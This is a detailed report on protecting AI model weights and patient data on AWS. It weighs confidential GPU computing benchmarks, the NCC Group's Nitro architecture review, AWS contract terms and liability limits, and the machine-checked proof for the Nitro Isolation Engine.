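More typically, one model stays loaded. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two such models on a Google Cloud machine. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 15.0% and 17.5% relative to normal mode. They write that throughput "drops by 17.7% and 21.1%" because they calculated the gaps relative to the slower, confidential run. The first word of an answer also took 22 to 28% longer to arrive.

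NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports the company's own figures for a newer GPU, the B300. The table gives every result as the share of normal throughput lost. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Test | Hardware | Model and workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Several models, swapped in and out | 31–41% |
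| Wang and colleagues | One H100 with TDX | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 with TDX | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 with TDX | Qwen2.5-72B, 1,024 tokens in and 256 out | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s with TDX | MiniMax-M2.7, 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s with TDX | MiniMax-M2.7, 1,024 tokens in and 256 out | 14.4% |
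| NVIDIA | B300 server with TDX | Qwen3.5-397B, 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% |

Much of the spread comes from delays in the commands the processor sends to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that each command takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. vLLM, a common serving program, sent about 185 commands for every step of text generation, which added more than two milliseconds to each step. Bundling the commands into one, called a CUDA graph, removes most of that delay. In a synthetic test, bundling cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. Asad and Grunseid's low single-GPU figure also depended on patches that were not yet standard in serving software. Wang and colleagues did not profile their system, so it is unclear whether the same fixes would have helped on the H100.

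Traffic between GPUs accounts for most of the rest, and software cannot remove this part. The loss is greatest while the GPUs process the prompt, before they generate any text. The hospitals' work seems likely to suffer from this, because a summary turns a long record into a short text. If the company spread its model over all eight GPUs, it might lose something like the 14.4% in the table, which is more than one GPU's output.

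It could avoid most of that by running a complete copy of the model on each GPU, because the model's 140 GB fits in a B200 and the copies would not need to exchange data. The test of Qwen2.5-72B is close to this arrangement, but Asad and Grunseid used a compressed version of that model, so their result is only a rough guide. They also measured training, where steps took 11 to 13% longer on eight GPUs in the better configurations and 24% longer in one that used lower-precision arithmetic.

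AWS is right that Nitro is easier to use. NVIDIA also advertises "no code changes", but it says customers must follow a supported configuration, and Asad and Grunseid needed patched software to reach their best results. Confidential mode also disables the usual GPU profiling tools, and NVIDIA's product terms require a paid licence for commercial use. Nitro's protection is also harder to misconfigure because it is always on. Wang and colleagues ran their confidential machine with Secure Boot, a check on startup software, switched off. That was harmless in a speed test, but a company could leave it off in production without noticing.

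Still, the speed comparison overstates Nitro's advantage, because a Nitro GPU instance avoids the overhead by not encrypting commands, PCIe transfers or NVLink traffic. A customer who chooses Nitro gives up protection from the hypervisor and from whoever signs it. At 3% overhead, eight confidential GPUs lose about a quarter of one GPU's output, and many owners of secret weights would probably accept that.

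### The hardware TEE that AWS does sell

EC2 offers one TEE that keeps out the hypervisor, AMD's SEV-SNP, which customers can turn on when they launch certain instances. AWS describes the terms in *AMD SEV-SNP for Amazon EC2 instances*. The processor signs its attestation report with a key that traces back to AMD, so customers don't have to rely on AWS's own assurance.

The limits are severe for anyone running AI:

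- **No GPUs.** AWS supports SEV-SNP only on some sizes of its M6a, C6a and R6a families, which are CPU-only.
- **Limited memory.** The largest supported size in each family has 128 GiB, or about 137 GB. The company's 140 GB of weights would not fit without compression, and the model would run slowly on ordinary processors anyway.
- **Few regions on shared servers.** Customers who share a physical server with others can use SEV-SNP only in Ohio and Ireland, for an extra 10% of the standard hourly price. On a dedicated server, it is available in every commercial region at no extra charge.
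- **No Nitro Enclaves.** An instance with SEV-SNP cannot create an enclave, so customers have to choose between AMD's protection from AWS and AWS's protection from their own staff. Hibernation is unavailable too.
- **Manual restarts.** When AWS schedules maintenance on a shared server, it gives 14 days' notice, and the customer has to stop or restart the instance to move it elsewhere.

The supported families use AMD's older Milan processors, and researchers have published attacks on encrypted memory that affect SEV-SNP. The company could still use such an instance for a small, sensitive job, such as holding decryption keys or removing names from records before they reach the model. But the weights would lose AMD's protection as soon as the company sent them to a GPU instance.

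### Whether any EC2 GPU instance has a confidential mode

As of December 5, 2026, probably no EC2 instance lets customers use NVIDIA's confidential mode. AWS and NVIDIA appear to have published nothing that identifies one. How strongly this lack of documentation supports that conclusion depends on the type of instance.

There is fairly strong evidence that AWS instances pairing GPUs with Intel or AMD processors cannot use NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, because the mode needs support from the CPU. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists AMD's Milan and Genoa processors with SEV-SNP, and Intel's Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids with TDX. AWS offers SEV-SNP only on instance families without GPUs, and its confidential computing page lists no TDX offering.

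The hardware is often capable of confidential computing. AWS's *Amazon EC2 G7e instances are now generally available* (2026) describes machines with up to eight RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs and fifth-generation Intel Xeon (Emerald Rapids) processors. NVIDIA lists both the GPU and the processor as supporting confidential computing. To offer it on these machines, AWS would have to enable TDX and let customers use it. It might also have to change how it rents the machines out, because NVIDIA's rules for confidential containers require every GPU in a server to be in confidential mode and belong to the same virtual machine.

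The argument from Intel and AMD is not conclusive for UltraServers, AWS's rack-sized machines, because they use NVIDIA's own processors. The first UltraServer of this kind was the GB200 system from the 2024 plan. AWS's launch announcement, *Amazon P6e-GB200 UltraServers now available for the highest GPU performance in EC2* (2025), describes it as "powered by the AWS Nitro System", which could include the promised encrypted flow or refer only to the usual cards and hypervisor. Five months later, AWS announced the successor in *Amazon EC2 P6e-GB300 UltraServers accelerated by NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* (2025), which gives figures for memory and computing power but does not mention encryption.

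The P7 machines that AWS launched on December 1, 2026 are the hardest case. Buck (2026) says in *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2* that they come as P7-Rubin instances and as P7-VeraRubin UltraServers, including Vera Rubin NVL72 systems. NVIDIA designed the NVL72 for confidential computing across a whole rack, and markets it as able to put 72 GPUs, 36 Vera processors and the links between them inside one protected domain. It is unclear whether AWS customers can turn this feature on. Buck concentrates on speed and software, and the only security benefit that Haranas reports from Matt Garman's keynote is the familiar one "through Nitro".

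AWS introduced its seventh-generation Nitro card at the same event. According to Haranas, Garman said the card has a bandwidth of 1.6 terabits per second, four times that of the previous card, and handles packets and messages at higher rates. The P7 UltraServers use it for their EFA networking. Nothing Haranas reports suggests that the card encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPU.

Launch announcements leave out many features, so an omission there is weak evidence by itself. But other documents support the same conclusion. Wilson's 2026 timeline of Nitro security milestones, which runs from the original launch in 2017 to the Nitro Isolation Engine, lists no confidential GPU, although AWS would have had good reason to include one. NVIDIA's confidential computing page links to Google Cloud's service and to talks about Azure's, but has no equivalent for AWS.

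A new NVIDIA product might change how far the protection reaches on GPU instances. According to Jiemian News' *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal on October 21, 2026, which lets developers of frontier models run sensitive workloads on a cloud provider's dedicated servers. The model's owner gets the whole machine and verifies it directly. EC2 also rents out bare metal servers, but the Nitro Security Chip stops customers from changing the firmware, so AWS itself would probably have to prepare the machines for Confidential Bare Metal.

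A customer can use the command in AWS's *Find EC2 instance types that support AMD SEV-SNP* to list every compatible type. The sample output contains only M6a, C6a and R6a sizes, and the command would not reveal a mode based on TDX or NVIDIA's Vera processors. For those, the customer would need to ask AWS which instance type, if any, returns an attestation report signed by the GPU with confidential mode switched on. A written assurance that the instance is "confidential" would not be enough, because AWS uses that word for every Nitro instance.

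### Trainium

Trainium is AWS's own chip for training and running models, so NVIDIA's confidential mode does not apply to it, and AWS would have to build an equivalent. The closest it has announced is the 2024 plan for an "end-to-end encrypted flow" on Trainium2, and there seems to be no public sign that AWS delivered it. AWS makes the general promise about operators and accelerators on its current confidential computing page but does not describe any encryption between the processor and the chip. Wilson says AWS enforces confidentiality across AI accelerators "by design", but his timeline has no Trainium milestone.

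Trainium4, the next generation, may not settle the question soon, since Haranas reports that AWS expects the machines to enter production in the second half of 2027. The improvements Garman listed were in computing power, memory and energy use, though, as with the P7, a feature could exist without being mentioned in a keynote. For now, the company should assume that its weights would be isolated on Trainium, with no documented encryption between the processor and the chip.

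Even a full confidential mode on Trainium would reduce dependence on AWS less than NVIDIA's does. NVIDIA can sign evidence about a GPU in somebody else's data centre, whereas AWS designs Trainium, runs the servers that contain it and would presumably sign the evidence too. If the company moved its model from NVIDIA GPUs to Trainium, it would no longer have to trust NVIDIA's closed firmware, but it would depend on AWS for the chip as well as everything around it.

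## What the NCC Group audit and the service terms establish

Almost everything public about the inside of a Nitro server comes from AWS. The main outside check is a review that AWS commissioned in late 2022 from NCC Group, a British security consultancy, which endorsed every claim it examined. AWS has also put its promise about operator access into the service terms that customers accept. The company in the example will probably show the hospitals both documents. The review is good evidence that AWS designed its administrative commands to keep staff away from customers' data, but NCC relied on AWS's description of how the system was built. The service terms make the promise part of a contract, but under the standard terms AWS would usually owe little money if it broke the promise.

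### What NCC Group looked at

NCC worked on the review from the last quarter of 2022 into the first quarter of 2023 and published the report on May 3. It also issued the full report in Spanish, as *API de AWS Nitro System y declaraciones de seguridad* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), a nine-page document dated April 11, 2023. *Public Report* (Redford, 2023), the notice on NCC's website, calls the work an "architecture review".

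NCC Group assessed whether Nitro's architecture supported seven claims supplied by AWS. It studied the administrative APIs, how AWS develops and deploys them, and the infrastructure they need. It considered what could be done by operators with access to the APIs, Nitro's developers, and other employees, including the staff who assign roles. It also looked for any other way into a server. NCC concluded that operators can reach a host only through these APIs, and that nobody else at AWS can use the APIs.

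NCC did not assess:

- the Nitro Hypervisor, Nitro's firmware or the software on the Nitro Cards
- the Nitro Cards themselves
- the EC2 control plane services in general
- the data centres and their physical security

These exclusions cover most of what the security of the company's weights depends on, especially the hypervisor. NCC examined the rules for sending commands to a server, but not the software that carries out those commands.

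The German edition, *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), adds that physical attacks were out of scope or part of other projects. AWS may therefore have commissioned separate reviews of physical attacks, but it does not seem to have published any.

NCC got most of its information by interviewing the Nitro team, including the lead engineer and several "distinguished engineers", a senior technical rank at AWS. AWS also showed NCC material by screen sharing and let it read five internal documents. The most important was a long description of the controls against operator access, which included threat models and an account of the trusted computing base. The others covered Nitro's early security design, EC2's internal certificates, the tokens that authorise API requests, and the software deployment pipeline. NCC read them on an AWS system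 and kept no copies. The Spanish edition has a note that parts of the pipeline document were "modified", probably a translation of "redacted".

NCC did not review the implementation of individual components in depth or do any hands-on testing. Redford and Kuan write that NCC cannot vouch that what AWS told it is accurate or that the implementation matches the design. If the code for a safeguard worked differently from the design an engineer described, NCC would probably not have noticed.

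### The seven claims and NCC's findings

NCC found that the architecture "fully supports" all seven claims. The table shortens each claim and gives Redford and Kuan's main reason for accepting it, along with a limit that matters for a customer.

| AWS's claim | What NCC found in the design | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| No employee can log in to a host | No command line, no way to add one, and no emergency exception | Covers people, not what the hypervisor can do |
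| No administrative API can reach customer content on a host | No API reveals content, moves it somewhere accessible or weakens its protection | NCC did not audit the code behind the APIs |
| No employee can reach content on instance storage or encrypted EBS volumes | No API can read the storage, and AWS always encrypts instance storage | Customers can still choose unencrypted EBS volumes |
| No employee can reach encrypted data on the network | Employees cannot get the keys or switch off the encryption | Does not cover traffic that travels unencrypted |
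| API access always requires authentication and authorisation | Each request needs a short-lived token for specific resources | An authorised operator can still disrupt some servers |
| API access is always logged | AWS records every request, including failed ones, and monitors the log constantly | The Nitro development team manages the log |
| Hosts run only tested, signed software from an authorised deployment service | Even a malicious developer has no way to add an unauthorised function | Depends on people following the procedures |

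The token system is an example of what NCC could check from documents. An operator receives a short-lived token that matches their identity and access rights and works only for the resources it names. Quotas limit how many resources the operator can affect in a given period. AWS keeps the list of access rights with the token service's code, so changes to those rights go through the same peer review as changes to the software. A dishonest operator might be able to stop a few instances before the quota or monitoring blocked further action. Redford and Kuan compare the possible damage to a small hardware failure, which is fair as long as no API can expose data.

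None of the seven claims mentions an instance's memory, which holds the decrypted weights and patient records, but NCC's findings on three of them imply that an AWS employee cannot read it remotely. To do so, the employee would have to log in, use an API that reads memory, or install software that does, and the first, second and seventh claims rule these out. This reasoning seems sound, but it relies on the hypervisor behaving as AWS describes, which NCC did not check.

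The seventh claim is the hardest to establish by interview. NCC accepted it partly because AWS employees have no business reason to see customers' data and AWS would suffer if they did. That argument is good for ordinary employees, but weaker if a rival bribes an engineer to steal valuable weights or a government orders AWS to cooperate.

NCC also reports that AWS's monitoring worked well in "red team" exercises, in which AWS's own staff acted as attackers. These exercises are the closest thing to a practical test in the report, but AWS ran them itself. NCC made no recommendations and listed no weaknesses for AWS to fix.

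### What "as a matter of design" means

Liguori quotes NCC's main conclusion, that "as a matter of design" it found no gaps that would compromise AWS's claims, and presents it as validation of the claims themselves. This overstates NCC's finding, which is that AWS employees should have no way to reach customers' data if AWS built Nitro as it described.

To see what this leaves open, suppose the code that stops an instance has a bug. When a stop command fails, the code copies part of the instance's memory into an error log that AWS collects. The design documents rule out this behavior. Some kinds of review would be more likely than others to find the bug.

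| Type of review | What the reviewers do | Would they find the bug? | Did NCC do this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture review | Read the design and question the engineers | Probably not, because the design is correct | Yes |
| Source-code audit | Read the program itself | Quite possibly, if they read that part | No |
| Penetration test | Attack a running system | Only if they trigger the failure and inspect the log | No |
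| Continuous verification | Repeat automated checks on every new version or running server | Yes, if the checks cover error logs | No |

After a source-code audit, the customer still needs some assurance that the audited code is the code on the server. A penetration test examines the real system, but the testers can try only a limited number of attacks. Continuous verification best suits software that changes as often as Nitro's. It can include formal verification, which AWS notes covers every possible scenario within its scope, not only those tested.

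NCC's architecture review is still useful. Early EC2 servers would have failed it because dom0 could access customers' memory by design. The review makes it fairly unlikely that Nitro's administrative APIs have an equally basic flaw.

### What has changed since the review

NCC's conclusions apply to Nitro as AWS presented it in late 2022 and early 2023. Redford and Kuan say that NCC gives no assurance about later technical changes or departures from policy, whether AWS chooses them or has to make them. That wording seems to include changes a government might force on AWS.

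The NCC review predates several parts of the system that matter for AI, including all of AWS's instances with Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, its Trainium2 machines and the seventh-generation Nitro card. On Wilson's timeline, attestation for whole EC2 instances dates from 2025 and the Nitro Isolation Engine from 2026, so NCC could not have assessed them either.

For a GPU customer, Redford and Kuan's report is limited by its scope as well as its age. It does not mention GPUs or AI accelerators, although AWS already rented out Nitro-based GPU instances in 2022. Its reasoning about logins and APIs probably applies to newer GPU instances if AWS manages them with the same commands and releases their software in the same way. But it does not establish whether AWS reliably clears GPU memory between customers, or who can reconfigure the switches that connect the GPUs.

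As of December 5, 2026, NCC's 2023 review appears to be the latest public review of Nitro by an outside firm. In his 2026 slides, Wilson still lists it as the independent review, alongside AWS's own white papers.

NCC has since reviewed another AWS product, EKS, which runs customers' software in containers across many servers (Natesan and Leadbeater, 2025, *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service Platform Architecture Security Review*). The company might well use EKS to manage copies of its model. Natesan and Leadbeater confirmed all eight of AWS's claims, which were mostly about the servers that coordinate the containers. They credited Nitro with protecting data in memory, but did not test it again.

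The EKS review has much the same limits as the Nitro one. It relied on interviews and documents, without hands-on testing. Natesan and Leadbeater accepted the claim that the commands AWS staff use to manage EKS cannot reach content on the customer's own servers. They accepted it because AWS restricts staff to an approved list of commands, but they did not review the list or the code that enforces it. EKS is more open than Nitro in one respect, because customers can switch on audit logs that show what AWS staff do through the cluster's API. A similar log of administrative commands sent to Nitro servers would help customers check AWS's claims themselves.

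AWS could commission a new review of its current GPU instances. Google did something similar for its AI service, Private AI Compute. NCC Group says Google hired it for a series of reviews of selected aspects of the service, starting in spring 2025.

AWS undergoes recurring SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 audits, which partly make up for the age of NCC's review. In a SOC 2 Type 2 audit, an accounting firm tests whether a company followed its stated controls over a period, often six to twelve months. The auditors might check that each software change in a sample had the required approval, or that former employees had lost their access. ISO 27001 auditors certify a company's system for managing security and return for regular checks.

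These audits can show that staff followed a procedure, which NCC's design review could not. But the auditors generally don't look for bugs in a hypervisor or try to read a GPU's memory. The company should ask AWS for its latest SOC 2 report, check which controls apply specifically to Nitro, and read any exceptions the auditors found.

### The clause on operator access

AWS (2026) makes its binding promise about operator access in section 96 of its Service Terms, dated May 11, 2026. AWS states that its personnel "do not have access to Your Content" on Nitro instances and have "no technical means or APIs" to "read, copy, extract, modify, or otherwise access" that content on an instance or an attached encrypted EBS volume. It also says that access to the administrative APIs "is always logged, and always requires authentication and authorization".

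The clause covers every Nitro instance at no extra charge. Its wording, "no technical means", goes further than a ban on misuse. It has no exception for maintenance or emergencies, whereas AWS's general rule against its staff remotely accessing customer data allows exceptions.

The clause doesn't mention GPUs, but a GPU that comes with an instance is most naturally read as part of that instance. "Your Content" probably also covers the GPU's output. Natesan and Leadbeater summarise AWS's public definition of customer content as including software, data and text that customers upload, and any results they compute from them. Under that definition, the weights, the patient records and the summaries would all count. Names and tags that the company gives its AWS resources do not count under the Service Terms, so the company should keep patients' and hospitals' names out of them.

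Other parts of the wording are narrower:

- The clause applies to "AWS personnel", whereas in the white paper AWS says "any system or person".
- It covers an encrypted EBS volume only while the volume is attached to a Nitro instance. Unencrypted volumes, detached ones and backup copies fall outside this sentence.
- It does not mention data travelling over the network, which was the subject of NCC's fourth claim.
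- It does not mention how AWS tests, signs and deploys software, the subject of the seventh claim.

The last omission is important because new software could give AWS staff a means of access that they don't have today. The clause is in the present tense, and AWS does not promise never to create such a means. If AWS did create one and left the clause unchanged, the clause would be false, and the customer could argue that AWS had broken the contract. But the Customer Agreement (AWS, 2026) also allows AWS to change the terms at any time by posting a new version, which customers accept by continuing to use the service. AWS promises 12 months' notice before it discontinues a "material functionality", with exceptions for emergencies and legal requirements. It is unclear whether the absence of operator access counts as a functionality.

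The main exception is for government orders, and it is in the Customer Agreement, not section 96. In that agreement, AWS promises not to access or use customers' content except as necessary to provide or maintain its services, or to comply with the law or a binding government order. It may also disclose content under such an order, and will notify the customer unless that would be illegal. If section 96 is true, AWS would have no way to obtain the decrypted weights from a running instance, so it could not hand them over. The contract does not cover what AWS would do if a government ordered it to build a way to obtain them.

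### What a customer could recover

If an AWS employee copied a company's model weights and sold them to a competitor, the company would first have to discover the theft. Its own logs would probably contain no record of it, and AWS holds the logs of its own administrative commands. AWS might report the theft, or the stolen model might turn up elsewhere, but the company would still have to show that the weights came from AWS and not from one of its own engineers.

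Even if the company could prove this, the Customer Agreement would limit what it could recover. AWS provides its services "as is" and disclaims any warranty that content will be secure. Section 96 of the Service Terms might override that disclaimer, since the Service Terms take priority where the two documents conflict. AWS could argue that they do not conflict, because a provider can state that its staff have no access and still limit what it pays if that statement is wrong.

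The terms severely limit payment. Neither side is liable for lost profits, lost customers or "the value of Your Content", which make up nearly all the damage from stolen weights. AWS's total liability also cannot exceed what the customer paid, in the previous 12 months, for the services that gave rise to the claim. If the company paid $50 an hour for its eight-GPU instance, the cap would be about $36,500 after one month and $438,000 after a full year. By comparison, training a 70-billion-parameter model can cost millions of dollars. The Service Terms' refunds for downtime would not help, because the service would have kept running during the theft.

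Customers in the European Union who contract with AWS's European company are better protected, because the disclaimers and caps do not limit liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. AWS revised these terms on September 9, 2025, according to its *Customer Agreement What's Changed* (2026). The parties might still have to argue over whether one employee's theft counts as misconduct by AWS. Elsewhere, the caps apply only as far as local law allows.

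A customer who contracts with AWS's main US company has to take most disputes to arbitration, where there is no jury and only limited review by a court. Either side can still ask a court to stop misuse of intellectual property. The customer might value a quick order against whoever holds its model weights more than damages.

The hospitals would have even less protection. They have no contract with AWS for this service, and the Customer Agreement gives outsiders no rights. They would have to rely mainly on their contract with the company and on privacy law. If they sued AWS over the leak, the company might have to pay AWS's costs, because customers agree to cover AWS's losses from third-party claims about their use of the service. In the EU, this does not apply to losses that AWS caused through gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

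These are AWS's standard terms, but the Service Terms allow for customers with a different agreement. A company with valuable weights should try to negotiate a higher liability cap for breaches of section 96, a duty to report any access by AWS staff, and notice before AWS changes the clause. It should also accept no more liability to the hospitals than it could afford to pay if AWS broke its promise.

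## What the machine-checked proof for Graviton5 covers

NCC Group's 2023 review did not cover the Nitro Hypervisor's code. AWS has since partly addressed this on servers with Graviton5, its newest general-purpose processor. It moved the code that controls access to customers' memory into a small component called the Nitro Isolation Engine, and produced a computer-checked mathematical proof that much of this component behaves correctly. The proof is strong evidence against bugs in the code it covers, but it does not yet cover the management of PCI devices, which include GPUs. AWS also has not publicly identified any server that combines Graviton5 with GPUs or Trainium chips.

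### How the engine controls memory

A processor divides memory into pages, often of 4 KB each. Every instance numbers its pages as if it had the machine to itself, so two instances on one server can both have a page 0. To find the real page, the processor uses a stage-two translation table, and each instance has its own. (Stage one is a separate table inside the instance, which its operating system uses to keep programs apart.)

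Suppose the company rents a Graviton5 instance to prepare patient records for its model, and shares the server with another customer. A tiny version of the stage-two tables might look like this:

| Instance | Page number inside the instance | Real page |
|---|---|---|
| The company's | 0 | 70 |
| The company's | 1 | 93 |
| The other customer's | 0 | 41 |
| The other customer's | 1 | 58 |

When the company's software reads its page 1, the processor fetches real page 93, which holds the patient records. The other customer cannot read that page because no entry in its table maps to it. If someone added an entry mapping the other customer's page 2 to real page 93, that customer could read the records, so whoever edits the tables controls which memory each customer can read.

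In a conventional design the hypervisor edits these tables, so a bug anywhere in that large program could create a wrong entry. On Graviton5 only the engine controls them. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025), which announced the design to other researchers on behalf of AWS, describes the engine as sitting beneath the rest of the hypervisor and separating the instances from the hypervisor and from each other. According to Saidi, the engine also controls access to the processor registers that hold an instance's data and to that instance's input and output devices.

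Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* traces the idea to the "separation kernel", a term John Rushby coined in 1981. A separation kernel enforces isolation and leaves every other decision to other software. The rest of the Nitro Hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create, how much memory they get and when they run. To carry out a decision that touches a virtual machine's memory or registers, it has to send the engine a request, called a hypercall. Giving the other customer one more page would go roughly like this:

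1. The hypervisor picks a real page and asks the engine to map it to the other customer's page 2.
2. The engine checks the request. If the hypervisor has picked page 93, through a bug or because an attacker controls it, the engine should refuse, because that page belongs to the company.
3. If the page is free, the engine adds the entry. The engine always erases memory before reuse, so the customer cannot read what an earlier instance left behind.

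The hypervisor can still stop the company's instance or deny it resources, but it should no longer be able to expose the records. Someone who secretly added a memory-reading function to the hypervisor would also have to change the engine to read the records.

### The properties AWS proved

Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input and every state in a mathematical model of a program. Saidi lists four kinds of property, which AWS establishes with two main proofs.

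**Functional correctness** means that each verified operation does what its specification requires. The specification has a precondition, which describes the system before the operation, and a postcondition, which describes it afterwards. AWS proves "total correctness", which means that an operation started in any state that meets the precondition always finishes, and does so in a state that meets the postcondition.

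Amazon Science gives the example of a virtual processor that sends a request to switch itself on. It must already be on to send the request, so the engine has to return the error code "AlreadyOn" and leave the rest of the system unchanged. Much of the security benefit comes from that last requirement, because it rules out side effects such as a stray entry in a translation table.

**Memory safety and the absence of runtime errors** follow from the same proof. Without runtime errors, the engine never stops because of an unexpected value. A crash would probably take down every instance on the server.

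**Integrity** means that an operation on one virtual machine leaves the private state of every other virtual machine alone. Suppose an operation on machine B takes the server from state *s* to state *s′*. Then for any other machine A:

private_A(*s′*) = private_A(*s*)

So the other customer cannot alter the company's patient records by starting, using or stopping its own instance.

**Confidentiality** is harder to define, because a secret can leak without anyone copying it. AWS uses a property called noninterference. Write *s* ≈ *t* if an observer can see no difference between two states of the server. The property is then:

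if *s* ≈ *t*, then step(*s*) ≈ step(*t*)

If the observer could not tell two states apart before an operation, the observer still cannot tell them apart afterwards, and so has learned nothing about the hidden data.

Amazon Science illustrates this with two simple machines, each with a public register and a private one. Both public registers hold 0, but the private register holds 0 on one machine and 1 on the other. An observer who sees only the public registers cannot tell the machines apart. Each machine then runs a program that sets the public register to 1 if the private register holds 1. This program fails the test because the public registers now differ and the observer can work out the private values, even though the program never copied them.

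For the company, the two states could be two servers that are identical except for its patient records. Another customer should see the same thing on both, whatever verified operations the engine performs.

The theorem has to allow some exceptions, because an instance that could reveal nothing would be useless. For example, an instance can't ask to shut down without revealing that request. Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who presented the work at the 2026 Interactive Theorem Proving conference (ITP), call these exceptions "permitted declassification flows". An outside reviewer would want to read the list of exceptions closely, since a valid proof could still permit a harmful leak if they were too broad.

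### How AWS built the proof

AWS wrote the engine in μRust ("micro Rust"), a subset of Rust that leaves out features that are hard to reason about, and wrote the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. People supply the specifications and guide the argument, and the software checks every step. Only a limited part of Isabelle's code can create a theorem, so a bug elsewhere in Isabelle should not produce a false theorem.

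For functional correctness, the proof works backwards from the required result to find the minimum that must be true before the code runs. For example, if a line of code adds *x* and *y*, they must be small enough for the sum to fit in the space available. AWS then has to show that the contract's precondition guarantees this.

To prove confidentiality and integrity, AWS uses a model that is simpler than the detailed specifications, with each operation happening in a single step. AWS proves that the model matches those specifications, then proves both properties on it.

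A real Graviton5 processor has 192 cores, which can send requests to the engine at the same time. The engine uses locks to keep those requests from interfering with each other. Mulligan reports that AWS proved the locks and similar mechanisms correct with two other tools, Iris and Verus. Amazon Science leaves its explanation of concurrent code to a future post. The way AWS joins these proofs to the main one seems a good place for outside experts to look for mistakes.

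The Isabelle/HOL work was about 260,000 lines long when Mulligan announced it in December 2025. It had grown to 330,000 lines by the time AWS made the engine generally available, which InfoQ (2026) covered in June 2026. These totals include both specifications and proofs, and they are a better measure of the effort involved than of how much the proof covers.

Amazon Science compares the project in scale to seL4, a small operating system kernel with its own landmark proof. *Isabelle/HOL*, a University of Washington repost of an Amazon article, reports that seL4's developers have observed no bugs in the verified parts of their code. That record is encouraging for this kind of proof, although seL4 still needs testing for the unverified parts and some of the assumptions.

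Saidi calls Nitro "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor", which is debatable. Columbia Engineering described SeKVM, a 2021 research system, as the first formally verified system for cloud computing, and Mulligan names SeKVM as one of AWS's inspirations. Amazon Science's narrower claim, that AWS was the first to deploy a formally verified hypervisor in a commercial cloud, is easier to defend.

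### Which operations the proof covers

AWS has described the coverage in different ways. Mulligan wrote that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations". On its Nitro product page, AWS says the engine proves isolation "with mathematical assurances" and mentions no gaps. Chong and colleagues use the phrase "for all operations" too, but then list what the proof currently covers and what AWS still has to add. Their list is the best guide:

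| Part of the engine | Covered? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Core virtual machine hypercalls | Yes | Set up, run and remove virtual machines |
| Guest power management | Yes | Switches virtual processors on and off |
| Utility hypercalls | Various ones | Support the other operations |
| Abort handling | Partly | Responds when a memory access or instruction fails |
| PCI device management | Not yet | Manages devices such as network cards, disks and GPUs |
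| Virtual interrupt controller | Not yet | Delivers signals to virtual machines, such as a device's notice that data has arrived |

Saidi agrees that the proof covers the hypercalls for bringing up, running and tearing down a virtual machine. He says it guarantees isolation for any sequence of events "covered by the verification". A real server also performs operations that the verification doesn't cover. If the engine's unverified code can write to the same tables as the verified code, a bug in the unverified code could undo that isolation.

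AWS also tests the engine, and Mulligan mentions Kani, a tool that automatically checks Rust code for certain kinds of error. The unverified parts therefore get more scrutiny than ordinary software. AWS plans to extend the proof to every major part of the engine that affects security, but Saidi gives no date.

### Why PCI devices matter for GPUs

GPUs connect to a server over PCIe. A PCIe device can usually read and write main memory without involving the processor, which lets a GPU fetch model weights quickly. But the tables that limit what an instance's code can read do not automatically limit a device, so the server needs similar tables for each device. A hardware unit called an IOMMU enforces them.

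Suppose the other customer had a GPU, and the engine mistakenly gave that GPU access to real page 93. The customer could use the GPU to copy the patient records, even if every table for the processor was correct. PCI device management presumably includes setting up this access and deciding which instance controls each device. For a GPU customer, the PCI device management code is probably the most important code still to verify.

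The gap also affects instances without GPUs, because the Nitro Cards that supply their disks and network connections are PCI devices too.

Extending the proof to PCI devices would still leave out what happens inside a GPU. The engine erases only main memory before reuse, so AWS has to clear the GPU's memory separately. Code on the main processor also cannot control every transfer between GPUs over NVLink. To cover the whole route of the company's weights, a proof would need to include the GPU's firmware, which NVIDIA writes.

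### Whether any AI server uses Graviton5

The first instance types with the engine, M9g and M9gd, have no GPUs or AI chips. AWS announced more Graviton5 instances on December 1, 2026. Dotson (2026), in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*, describes one type built for fast networking and others with up to 120 terabytes of local storage or 3 terabytes of memory. He calls the networking type G9gn, which resembles the names of AWS's GPU families, but mentions no GPU in it.

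AWS's UltraServers with NVIDIA GPUs use NVIDIA CPUs, and its G7e instances use Intel CPUs. Haranas does not name the CPU in the new P7-Rubin instances, and Dotson does not name the one in Trainium3 servers. AWS designs both Graviton and Trainium, so it could easily pair them. A customer considering Trainium should ask AWS which CPU the server uses and whether the engine's proof covers how it assigns Trainium chips.

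For now the company could use Graviton5 for tasks that support the model, such as preparing patient records. A 3-terabyte instance could hold all the weights, but it would run the model slowly. Once the company sends the weights or records to a GPU server with another kind of processor, the proof no longer covers them.

### What the proof takes for granted

AWS proved the properties for the engine's source code, using a mathematical description of the Graviton5 processor. Saidi says the proof assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. A compiler bug could turn correct source code into a program that skips a check, and a processor flaw could let an instance read memory despite a correct translation table.

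Proofs of this kind usually model the contents of memory and registers but not how long each operation takes, so they tend to leave out timing side channels. The proof also does not cover attacks that tap the server's wiring, because these bypass the engine.

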